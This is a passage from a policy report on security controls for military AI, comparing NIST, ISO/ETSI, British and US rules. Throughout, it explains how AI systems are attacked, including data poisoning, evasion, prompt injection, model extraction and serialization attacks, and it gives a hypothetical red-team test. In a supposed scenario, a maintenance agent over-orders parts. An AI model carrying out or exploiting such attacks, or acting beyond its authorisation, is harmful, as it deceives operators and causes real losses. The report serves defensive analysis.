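That last phrase appears often in the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first of three working sessions reports that reviewers found it ambiguous and thought it might hide places where AI changes the risk. NIST prefers to replace it with a statement that no AI-specific considerations were identified, but the preferred definition still adds that the existing security programme is sufficient within acceptable risk. NIST passed over a more useful version, with a reminder that organisations should apply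 their safeguards to AI components, their connections and their outputs. The outputs matter for the brigade because a false label does its damage there.

NIST also wants to drop the draft's priority levels, because a hospital, a shop and a power company would rank the outcomes differently. This is fair for a document with such a wide audience, but one alternative would have rated how far AI changes each practice as minimal, significant or substantial. A small security staff in any sector could have used those ratings to decide where to look first.

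Suppliers get more attention in the plans for the next draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third session proposes minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, which would extend the software list the Pentagon already wants. The fields include the model's version, the sources of its training data, its known limitations, the datasets used to adapt it and a hash of its weights. With such a list, the brigade could confirm which version of the classifier was running and whether it had been trained on the poisoned batch of winter pictures. NIST admits that the standards and tools for these lists are immature.

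NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. In mid-November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft. The final Profile will contain recommendations rather than requirements, and *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) describes it as voluntary for most organisations. However, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and courts may treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care. That would give a defence contractor with civilian customers a reason to follow it even if the army did not order it to.

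### ISO, IEC and ETSI

The international bodies ISO and IEC publish joint standards that a contractor may already use. ISO/IEC 5338, from which Kassai took his eight stages, describes the processes for building, running and retiring an AI system. It adds AI-specific work, such as data engineering and continuous validation, to processes from older software standards. An auditor could check whether a contractor has these processes, but the standard does not set a security level for the resulting model. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts a general risk management standard to AI and gives only advice.

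ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and independent auditors can certify the organisation against them. The auditors check whether it has assigned responsibilities, assessed its AI risks and chosen controls for them. A certificate would be evidence that the brigade's contractor is well organised, but not that the classifier can recognise a tank under netting.

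ISO/IEC 27090 addresses attacks most directly, as it covers security threats to AI systems. It too is guidance, and ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, has gone further with EN 304 223, its baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. The standard grew out of a British code of practice and has 13 principles, divided into provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers must have every model they release tested as part of a security assessment. An assessor can check that the test took place, but the standard sets no pass mark, so a classifier that missed half the vehicles under camouflage netting could still satisfy this provision.

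A defence ministry can put any of the five standards in a contract, because none of them excludes defence use. But they are not written for defence, so the ministry would have to add the military requirements itself, such as protection against an attacker who controls the scene in front of the camera.

### Attacks against existing controls

The table compares the main attacks on AI components with controls already in NIST's catalogue. "Covered as written" means a competent team could apply the existing requirement to a model without further guidance. "Covered after adjustment" means the requirement works once someone specifies what it means for a model. "No dependable control" means a capable attacker would have a good chance of success even against a correctly implemented control.

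| Attack | Main controls | What the controls require | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a delivered model file | SI-7, SR-11 | Detect unauthorised changes and counterfeit components | Covered as written |
| Overload | SC-5 | Limit the effects of the denial-of-service events that the organisation names | Covered as written |
| Poisoning inside the contractor's own network | AC-6, CM-2, SI-7 | Restrict access, record the approved configuration, detect unauthorised changes | Covered after adjustment |
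| Model extraction | AC-6, SC-7(10) | Restrict access, prevent information from leaving and test whether it can | Covered after adjustment |
| Training data recovery | SC-7(10), SI-19(6) | Prevent information from leaving, add noise to results to protect personal data | Covered after adjustment |
| Poisoning at an outside supplier | SR-4, SA-11(2) | Record where components and data came from, analyse threats during development | No dependable control |
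| Evasion | SI-10, SI-4(2), SA-15(1) | Check that inputs are valid, analyse events in near real time, measure quality | No dependable control |
| Prompt injection | SI-10, AC-6 | Check that inputs are valid, restrict access | No dependable control |

Existing controls extend most easily to tampering, because SI-7 covers software and information, and a model file is both. NIST makes the same point about secrecy in the first *Discussion Essay*, which says that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. The controls extend almost as easily to overload, because SC-5 lets the organisation specify which events to guard against. The brigade can specify "documents that take the summariser more than two minutes" and set a time limit. The draft overlay adds that a model can overload its own servers by retraining without limit, a danger that a signals officer might miss.

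CM-2, the control that covers the approved list of system components and settings, needs adjusting to address poisoning inside the contractor's network. An integrity check can protect only items on that list. According to the NIST outline, ordinary lists may leave out model designs and machine learning libraries, and organisations should also include data and pipeline settings. The outline also extends AC-6, which limits each account to the access it needs, to training pipelines, so that a program that trains the maintenance predictor cannot alter the classifier's images.

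Model extraction is harder to stop when the attacker has permission to use the model. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving, which a network team would normally take to mean copied files. NIST extends it to model and training data that leak through normal use, and suggests tests for such leaks. Limiting queries would also help. If an attacker needed 100,000 labelled pictures to imitate the classifier, and each account were limited to 1,000 queries a day, the theft would take 100 days from one account, giving the brigade time to notice.

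SI-19(6), one of NIST's candidates for the overlay, is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a result reveals very little about any one record. The catalogue's text is about personal data, so the control has to be adapted to military records. Even then, it would hide a single truck's history better than the fleet's general condition. An enemy who wants to know how ready the brigade was last spring needs only the fleet's condition, so the adapted control has to include limits on who can query the predictor.

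SR-4 can work as intended and still miss an enemy's poisoning of a supplier's data, as it did with the striped tanks. Checking a sample helped there because 200 of the 40,000 pictures had the wrong label. If the enemy had altered only 20, a reviewer who opened 600 pictures would have had about a 26 per cent chance of seeing one. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues also includes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker subtly changes the pictures but every label is correct, so a reviewer could open all 40,000 and find nothing wrong.

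In the outline, NIST matches evasion to four controls, which call for an analysis of changes, threat modelling, quality measures and the reuse of lessons from earlier systems. All four can make the next version of the classifier harder to fool, but none of them stops a tank under new netting from evading the version already in use. The discussion of SI-4(2) describes automated monitoring that identifies attempts at evasion, but it gives no method for doing this, and an assessor could not tell from the text whether a given monitor was good enough.

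The draft overlay provides little guidance on prompt injection because it covers predictive AI. Under SI-3(8), it suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. That is reasonable for engine readings, which should contain only numbers. If NIST used the same check in the generative overlay, the check would be open to the NCSC's objection that a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

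NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the second session gives better recommendations for agents, which are to treat all outside content as untrusted, keep instructions from different sources apart and require strong checks before an agent uses a tool. Together with AC-6, these measures can limit what a deceived agent does. They do less for the brigade's summariser, which has no tools. A planted document harms the brigade by changing a paragraph that the commander reads, and the summariser needs no extra access to write that paragraph.

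### Adjusted controls or new ones

NIST holds that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". It notes that many organisations already know the catalogue and have methods for assessing its controls. Reviewers of the Profile also felt strongly that NIST should not invent something separate for AI. ENISA similarly argued that AI is software, despite its peculiarities.

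The best argument for this view is that security controls have never depended on a full specification of behaviour. Nobody can fully specify how a large operating system will behave, let alone a clerk. Organisations manage both by limiting their access, recording what they do, having someone else check important decisions and preparing for failure. For example, a forged letter can deceive a clerk, so organisations usually require a second signature for large payments. On this view, a language model is another unreliable participant, and the controls in the catalogue have been used to manage such participants for decades.

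Requiring a second signature works well when the danger lies in an action, such as sending a message or deleting a file, but less well when it lies in the content, because the brigade added the classifier to obtain its labels. If an analyst must confirm every label, the classifier saves little time, and if the analyst checks only one in 20, most false labels go through. A netting pattern that fools one copy of a classifier will also fool every identical copy in the army, whereas clerks do not all make the same mistake on the same night.

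The argument for new controls starts with how AI models behave. Some reviewers told NIST that standard controls do not fully cover prompt attacks, stolen weights and training data risks. Megas and colleagues describe AI behaviour and vulnerabilities as more "contextual, dynamic, opaque, and harder to predict" than those of other systems, and regard some vulnerabilities as inherent to the model or its training data. An assessor has no complete list of correct labels to check a classifier against, so a system could pass every control assessment while its most important risk remained unmeasured.

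The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what organisations have asked NIST to provide for agents. The most common requests include an overlay for agents and a deterministic enforcement layer, which is ordinary software that uses fixed rules to block forbidden actions whatever the model produces. Princeton's filing argues that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, well above that of current agents. For an agent that took 200 actions a day, the lower figure would mean an average of one failure every five days and the higher figure one every 500 days, though neither average would hold under attack.

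The catalogue already contains much of this. A layer that blocks forbidden actions is a form of access enforcement, control AC-3, and a reliability target fits under SA-15(1), so a second catalogue for the same requirements would be wasteful. But a blocking layer cannot verify whether there is artillery in the north, and SA-15(1) is only as good as the tests and numbers that somebody puts into it. For most attacks in the table, the remaining work is to write those tests and numbers. Evasion and prompt injection still need research, because engineers do not yet have a defence against them and rewording a control will not create one.

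The case for new rules is strongest in incident response. According to the Institute's summary, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing US definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Suppose the brigade let its maintenance predictor place orders, and it ordered 4,000 gearboxes for 400 trucks. Nobody broke in, no file changed, and the log would show a permitted account making a permitted purchase. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now accepts that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. The agency plans to revise its incident guide, with one part on cyberattacks and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If NIST publishes the second part, the brigade will have a procedure for handling the gearbox order even if it never learns whether an attacker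 was involved.

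## Britain: risk ownership in place of accreditation

NIST's overlays will help a programme choose controls for a model, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Until July 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence had accreditors assess each system and approve it for use. Now the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for delivering the system, also accepts its cyber risk. Under the American procedure, a separate authorising official accepts the risk.

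The ministry calls its approach Secure by Design and applies it to everything from office networks to weapons. A second policy, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, adds requirements for AI.

### Why accreditation ended

In *Secure by Design* (2023), a blog post announcing the change, the Ministry of Defence complained that teams often added security only at the end of a programme, when design flaws are expensive to fix. If engineers have built the brigade's summariser and its shared map around one administrator account, separating the two a month before delivery could mean rebuilding both. Mark Parkin told Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, that suppliers largely saw accreditation as "a risk transfer exercise", because the government had signed off the product. They had little incentive to improve its security while the accreditation lasted.

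The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), a notice to industry, sets out the main duties, while the full rules are in an internal policy, JSP 440 Leaflet 5C. The senior responsible owner publishes a risk appetite, which is the amount of cyber risk the programme will tolerate. A security lead in the delivery team chooses a risk assessment method and a control framework, which can be NIST's catalogue. The team keeps a register that lists each risk with its controls and accountable owner, and reviews the risks at least quarterly. The old accreditors became cyber security assessors, who give an independent opinion.

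The ministry has since changed the guidance more than the principle. The policy had not fully answered the questions of people trying to apply it, so the ministry wrote clearer guidance and put it on a public website (Leach, 2025, *Secure by Design*). Logiq, a security company that helped the ministry introduce Secure by Design and sells advice on it, describes two later changes for suppliers in *DART Accreditation and What MOD Assurance Looks Like in 2026*. In May 2025 the ministry stopped requiring suppliers to register services that process its information. In March 2026 it confirmed that a Defence Cyber Certification at the right level counts as evidence that a supplier meets the controls in its contract. The certificate covers the supplier's organisation but not individual products.

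### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Part 1 of JSP 936. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review fell due in November 2026. The document covers object recognition in surveillance, planning tools and some uses of language models, but not common office assistants where the resulting risk is low. The rules would still apply if the brigade ran its summariser on an office assistant, because the commander plans from the result.

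Teams must analyse the threats and vulnerabilities that a model will face where the force intends to use it, including data poisoning and misleading inputs as well as ordinary breaches. They must then put suitable safeguards in place, document the source of all training and test data, and tell the risk owner about every known remaining vulnerability. The ministry warns that traditional approaches to security risk "may not be satisfactory" for AI, and that a system may need to monitor and defend itself.

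JSP 936 has no list of controls or pass marks, so a team learns which questions to answer but not how resistant to attack the model has to be. The Ministry of Defence prefers civil standards where they exist, so a programme could borrow requirements from ETSI's standard for AI.

Security, safety and ethics each need separate approval. Security follows Secure by Design and the owner's risk appetite. Safety engineers write a safety case, which must include the security risks specific to AI. Every use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. The service or command concerned approves uses rated minor or moderate. Uses rated major need approval from a defence-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee, and those rated critical need approval from the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, ministers.

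The ethics route matters for security because the ministry's ethical principles require AI to be "reliable, robust and secure". A serious weakness in the brigade's classifier is therefore also an ethical risk, which can move the decision to someone outside the programme.

The analyses can also conflict. A safety engineer may want the summariser to keep running after a failed check so that the commander still has intelligence, while a security officer may want it to stop. An official *Cyber security advisory* on such conflicts recommends, among other things, a way to escalate requirements that fall outside a system's scope. The summariser's team would need this because the summariser depends on accurate map labels, which the team does not control.

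### The summariser's route into service

Suppose the brigade is British and an army programme is buying the summariser for 20 headquarters. The senior responsible owner is probably a senior officer or civil servant who will never work in the truck. This person accepts the cyber risk, although the commander who reads the page will face the consequences.

The team first records what the summariser is for, what data it reads and who will run it. Under Ministry of Defence rules, it must then test the model across the conditions of intended use, including realistic edge cases, and show that it behaves safely when an input falls outside those conditions. The developers must set aside some data, which a separate team uses for verification. This is a useful check on performance, but the separate team may still work for the supplier.

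Outside review is less certain. The 2023 notice requires the delivery team to show both the owner and a cyber security assessor that the risks are within the appetite, before the system handles ministry data and again before it goes live. The announcement that year promised independent reviews "at key stages". By 2026, according to Logiq, independent assessors took part only in selected cases, where they pointed out risks without deciding whether a system was secure. This was only partly a retreat, since a 2023 article in IT Brief UK had already said that assurance teams would concentrate on the most challenging programmes and make spot checks elsewhere. A program that condenses reports into one page of text may not be considered challenging enough to get that closer attention.

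The team produces a self-assessment every time. Logiq's *MOD Secure by Design* (2026) explains that the ministry's tracking tool generates a Statement of Assurance, which is not a certificate but a record of the security status the owner has accepted. Other government departments use a similar tracker, and its instructions, *Tracking Secure by Design progress*, warn that a "High" confidence profile does not necessarily mean that a service is secure.

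Once the summariser is in use, each page must state that AI helped to produce it. Staff must monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate". An expert check is recommended, but not compulsory, when its output supports a risky decision. Making only the monitoring compulsory seems the wrong way round for a language model, because its errors read like ordinary prose.

After an update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new. It repeats the ethical risk assessment only if a material change in scope or output suggests a different level of risk. If the supplier sends a new model every month and the team reviews cyber risk every quarter, two out of every three versions could be introduced and replaced between reviews. Each would have passed its tests, but those tests might not include an attack. A version that is better at following the staff's instructions may also be better at following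 an enemy's. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the ministry for not yet making its rules on monitoring and modification concrete.

### An assurance case for the summariser

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) defines assurance in almost the same way, as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, also organises all the evidence around explicit claims, which the team must maintain for as long as the system operates.

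The main claim for the summariser might be that staff who plan from its page, once an analyst has checked it, take no greater risk than if they planned from a page written by hand. JSP 936 allows an AI system to be compared in this way with whatever it replaces. The main claim would depend on five supporting claims, and the evidence for them here is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
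|---|---|---|
| The summariser can only write its page | Testers find no way to make it send messages or alter the map | An upgrade adds a tool |
| Hidden instructions rarely change the page | A red team plants 200 documents and none succeeds | The enemy tries a method the red team did not |
| Analysts catch invented statements | In a trial at normal working speed, they find 96 of 100 | Analysts are more tired in war |
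| The page omits nothing important | Analysts write their own version of one page in ten and compare | An instruction suppresses one rare subject |
| The version in use is the version tested | Hashes of the model file and a record of its settings match | Someone rewrites the model's standing instructions without recording it |

An analyst who compares each statement with its source will notice invented statements but not omissions. This check would not reveal a hidden instruction to ignore reports from the north, because every sentence on the page would still be true.

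The red team's result is also weaker evidence of security than it looks. If none of 200 planted documents succeeds, the success rate for documents of that kind is below about 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that upper limit, an enemy who planted 50 such documents would have a 53 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

The summariser's assurance case does not cover some failures. False information about artillery in a captured paper would mislead a human author too, so it does not invalidate a comparison between the summariser's pages and human-written ones. False labels on the map need an assurance case for the classifier, and the summariser's team has to review its own argument when the contractor retrains the classifier.

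This format shows more clearly than a list of controls what nobody has tested, but it does not define how much evidence is enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports a discussion with people who would have to use such cases for certification. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria for this were a problem. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science. In addition, a team that writes its own case can leave out a row it would fail.

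### Who should accept the risk

The people who build and run a system know things an outsider would take weeks to learn, such as which connection the summariser does not need. They also see the problems that delay causes. An accreditor who would be blamed for a leak, but not for leaving a brigade without summaries, has a reason to refuse too often. An owner who has accepted a risk in writing also cannot later say that the accreditor approved it.

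However, the owner's job is to deliver. The programme may get credit for the summariser this year, while a successful attack might come after the owner has moved to another post. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Problem Book* (2025), a list of research problems the ministry wants help with, concedes that for a military capability cyber security "will always be a secondary goal". According to *Secure by Design (SbD) Resources Workshop* (2025), the owner signs off on risk but "does not need to be cyber qualified". An unqualified owner has to rely on the security lead, whom the leader of the delivery team appoints and funds. Pressure to deliver is also growing. *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026), a letter from the defence secretary and the ministry's other leaders, asks everyone in defence to be bold and to adopt AI faster than Britain's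 adversaries.

The ministry has kept some checks. Programmes must show that they are cyber ready when they ask for investment approval, and auditors and specialist cyber teams can see their risk registers. The Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design* (2025), a review of the first two years, says that the ministry's experts now act as "trusted advisors". This probably improves designs, but it also makes it hard for advisers to reject a design they helped to choose.

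The ethics ratings have a similar weakness. They depend on residual risk, which the team estimates by assuming its controls work as intended. A team that is more optimistic about its controls can therefore have its estimate reviewed by someone less senior. Suppose the summariser is rated major risk without an analyst's check and moderate with one. The army can then approve it without going to a defence-wide body. If analysts skip the check on busy nights, the brigade is running a major-risk system that nobody outside the army has approved.

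Returning to accreditation would mean discovering security problems late again. A better remedy would leave the decision with the risk owner but remove the owner's influence over the evidence. A red team that the programme neither chooses nor pays could test any model whose output is used in planning or targeting, confirm the residual risk rating, and report its findings to both the owner and the owner's superior. The owner could still accept a bad result, but would have to explain that decision in writing to someone who did not need the system delivered by a set date.

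### What official reviews have found

*Laying the Groundwork* is the Ministry of Defence's report on how its organisations apply JSP 936. It draws on statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Each organisation appoints one to oversee its use of AI, but these officers do not test or certify systems. The ministry describes its progress as at a "formative stage". The most significant challenge in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry acknowledged that it still had work to do to turn high-level policy into guidance for particular uses.

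The shortage is a problem for a system that relies on each programme to judge its own risk, because twenty programmes need twenty competent security leads, whereas a central team can share a few experts. The Problem Book raises the same concern about cyber skills and adds that the ministry and its suppliers sometimes cannot show each other the evidence because of secrecy, export rules or commercial interests. If the summariser's supplier will not disclose its training data, the owner has to accept a risk that nobody in the ministry can examine.

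A House of Lords committee examined part of the subject, AI in weapon systems, in its report *Proceed with Caution*. The Ministry of Defence replied in February with *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Both documents predate the November 2024 edition of JSP 936, so neither can show how it works in practice.

There is little public evidence about results. Neither the two-year review of Secure by Design nor the senior officers' report gives the number of systems that assessors examined, how often an owner overruled them, or how many AI components failed a security test. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether owners accept more risk than accreditors did. The ethical risk toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936 is also not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a set of discussion cards made with the ministry's research laboratory. A Defence AI Centre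 handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as building on JSP 936, gives suppliers some idea of the evidence they will need.

The ministry is responding to the skills shortage with more training and shared guidance. The June 2026 letter also includes a plan to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore quick tests for any model. Such tests could give owners an independent opinion without having to arrange one themselves. They would cover the summariser's model, but somebody would still have to test the summariser with the brigade's documents and tired analysts. This testing may be needed soon, because the first task of the ministry's new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce is to build AI that processes intelligence quickly to support operational decisions.

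## US law on AI security and on suppliers

The US Congress has put some AI security requirements into law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that it passes every year. Britain's rules, by contrast, are Ministry of Defence policy, which the ministry can change on its own. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 covers the security of the Defense Department's own AI, section 1513 covers security at its suppliers, and section 1532 covers AI that the department may not use.

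### A policy for the department's own AI

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to establish a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover the whole life of an AI system. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, adopt industry-recognised frameworks, and set training requirements for staff.

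Congress also listed attacks that the policy must address, including model serialization attacks and jailbreaks. In a model serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in a saved model file, and the code runs when a server loads the file. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) has a partly different list for the supplier framework. The table compares both lists with the main attacks on a network like the brigade's.

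| Attack | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a model file | Named, along with serialization attacks | Named |
| Data poisoning | Not named | Named |
| Prompt injection | Named | Not named |
| Model extraction | Named | Named as theft |
| Training data recovery | Named as data leakage | Named as unintended exposure |
| Evasion | Not named | Not named |
| Overload | Not named | Not named |

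Evasion is the most serious omission, because existing controls offer no dependable defence against it. The list in section 1512 suits chatbots better than drone cameras. Both lists are open-ended, and the standards under section 1512 must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which the department could read to include evasion, such as putting netting over a truck. But it could also write a policy that covers every attack Congress named and omits evasion.

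Congress also ordered a review of how well the department secures its AI, with a report due to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must assess the risks of AI software that staff use, with or without permission, and identify gaps in existing security measures against threats specific to AI. An authorising official would probably find that list of gaps more useful than the policy itself.

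### A framework for suppliers

Section 1513 requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The definition of what they must protect includes source code, model weights, the methods used to develop the system, the training data, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. For the brigade's classifier, this would cover the weights file, the 40,000 winter photographs and the contractor's test programs.

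The framework must be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm. Companies with the most capable AI would need protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government's classified and military networks. The department must then write the requirements into its procurement rules, or "take other similar action", so that they bind contractors.

The poisoned winter photographs show a gap in who must comply. The requirements apply to a "covered entity", which is one that has an agreement with the department. The brigade's contractor has such an agreement, but the commercial supplier of the photographs, where the enemy broke in, has a contract only with the contractor. The framework could still require the contractor to check what it buys or to pass the security requirements down to its own suppliers, but the department would have to write that in.

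The law also requires the Secretary to weigh the harm from slower AI development against the benefit of lower security risk. That is sensible in principle, but the harm is easier to measure than the benefit, so officials will tend to choose speed. Suppose a test with netting delays the winter classifier by three weeks, during which analysts label photographs by eye. The brigade can count the photographs they fail to reach, but not the tanks it would have missed without the test, because that number depends on what the enemy has discovered.

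In a strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), who quote the memo in *The NDAA*, conclude that Congress may have to be persistent in checking that the department gives serious weight to risks such as tampering.

### What the department has delivered

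By the end of August, the department owed Congress the policy under section 1512, the report on its review, and an update on section 1513, which was due on 16 June. The public record does not show that it delivered any of them. It may still have met the deadlines, because the law required it to send the report and the update to committees, not to publish them. Three weeks before the deadline for the report, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described it as still owed.

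The department's software instruction of September 2026 took effect twelve weeks after the new policy was due, but it still refers suppliers to the older Tailoring Guide for AI cybersecurity requirements. The most likely explanation is that no new policy had replaced the guide, since a policy is hard to keep secret when the people it binds have to read it. However, the department may regard the guide as part of its answer to Congress.

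The supplier framework has no deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the department's last major security program for contractors started with the NDAA for fiscal 2020 and took effect only in late 2025. At that pace, the AI framework would take effect around the end of 2031. A contractor that retrains the classifier every three months would have delivered about 24 versions by then.

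Section 1533 of the act may supply some of the missing pass marks. It orders a team of senior technology officials to write a standard way of assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model with few users could be exempt. The brigade's summariser has perhaps sixty users in one headquarters, and whether it counts as major may depend on whether users in every brigade are counted together.

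### The certification scheme that section 1513 builds on

Congress told the department to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing schemes, and it named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks that defence contractors protect the government's information on their own computers. It has three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information, and the company assesses itself. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as many engineering drawings. Depending on the contract, the company either assesses itself or hires an accredited outside assessor. Government assessors carry out the assessment at level 3.

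The department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases over three years. Phase I required only self-assessments. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many companies with controlled unclassified information to pass an outside assessment. On 13 July the department suspended Phase II and all later milestones and announced a 60-day review (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026).

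Contractors must still protect the information by meeting NIST's Special Publication 800-171, the standard for such information on company networks, and must still report cyber incidents. They assess themselves, and the government checks some of them. Squire Patton Boggs' *Department of Defense suspends CMMC Phase II implementation and seeks industry input* (2026) explains that programme offices may no longer require an outside certificate and must remove that requirement from existing solicitations and contracts. They may still ask for other protections that law and regulation allow, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The brigade's programme office might therefore still be able to require a netting test.

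### The case for the suspension and the case against

The department's main argument is about cost. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said that prohibitive costs and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small firms and new entrants away from defence work, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses to comply. At a congressional hearing in November, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. A small AI firm facing such costs could reasonably decide to sell to civilian customers instead.

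The argument for outside assessment is that companies are poor judges of their own security, and a case from the same month illustrates it. Two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, paid $13 million to settle allegations that they had claimed payment for years without meeting the security requirements in their contracts. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged missing security plans, missing controls and inaccurate assessments between 2018 and 2024. The department did not identify a particular breach, and the settlement does not prove the allegations. If they are right, self-assessment failed for more than six years at a company that made equipment for the Army and the Missile Defense Agency.

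The settlement also supports the department's position a little, since it shows that a company can pay heavily for misreporting its security. But prosecutors act years later, and a fine paid in 2032 would not recover the classifier's weights if an enemy had copied them in 2026.

Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different companies. Outside assessment makes little sense for a firm that handles one mildly sensitive drawing, but much more for a firm that holds the weights of a model used in every brigade. An AI framework could make this distinction, because section 1513 requires security in proportion to the harm.

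### What the review recommended

*Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages, with over half supporting the pause. Companies that found the scheme too expensive had the most reason to respond, so the level of support is weak evidence about the scheme's merits. Davies said that the scheme should become more dynamic and depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. This criticism applies especially to AI, because suppliers often retrain their models.

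Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Its best-documented conclusion concerns the marking of controlled unclassified information. A hearing witness quoted in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* said clearer marking would do most to reduce the number of companies that face these costs. Firms at the same hearing said unclear markings made them protect whole packages of data when only a small part was sensitive.

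Marking would be difficult for AI. The 40,000 winter photographs came from a commercial supplier, so each one may be harmless and need no marking. But an enemy who obtained a model trained on them could learn which vehicles the army can recognise in snow. A scheme that marked only the photographs could miss the model's weights, the file an enemy would most want. Section 1513 avoids this problem by listing weights separately as something to protect.

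Even a complete version of CMMC would cover only part of the risk. The contractor could be fully certified and still deliver the classifier that mistakes striped tanks for lorries, because the poisoned pictures came through an ordinary purchase. The department would also have to test the model itself, and such tests do not fit easily into a scheme designed to protect documents.

### AI from named countries

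Section 1532 bars the department from using or buying AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it names the Chinese developers DeepSeek and High Flyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary can waive the ban case by case, for example for research, evaluation or counterterrorism. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* adds that the ban extends to contractors and to companies under the influence or control of those countries.

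One advantage of a ban by origin is that an official can apply it without understanding the model. Refusing the product is reasonable because a hostile government could order a company to build in a hidden flaw that testers might never find. The waiver for evaluation is also useful because it lets red teams study models that an enemy may be using.

The ban is harder to enforce when a model has passed through several organizations. Suppose the brigade's contractor downloaded a Chinese language model, trained it further on military reports and delivered it under a new name. The brigade could not identify the model's origin from the page of intelligence it produces every six hours, and would need provenance records that go back to the original weights. The ban also does not ensure that the remaining models are secure, since an enemy can poison training photographs in the United States too.

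### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the department also excluded an American supplier, Anthropic, in a dispute over how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was the first maker of frontier AI (the most advanced kind) whose models ran on the government's classified networks. The company refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful use", and negotiations failed.

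President Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in work for the department.

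The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which largely explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
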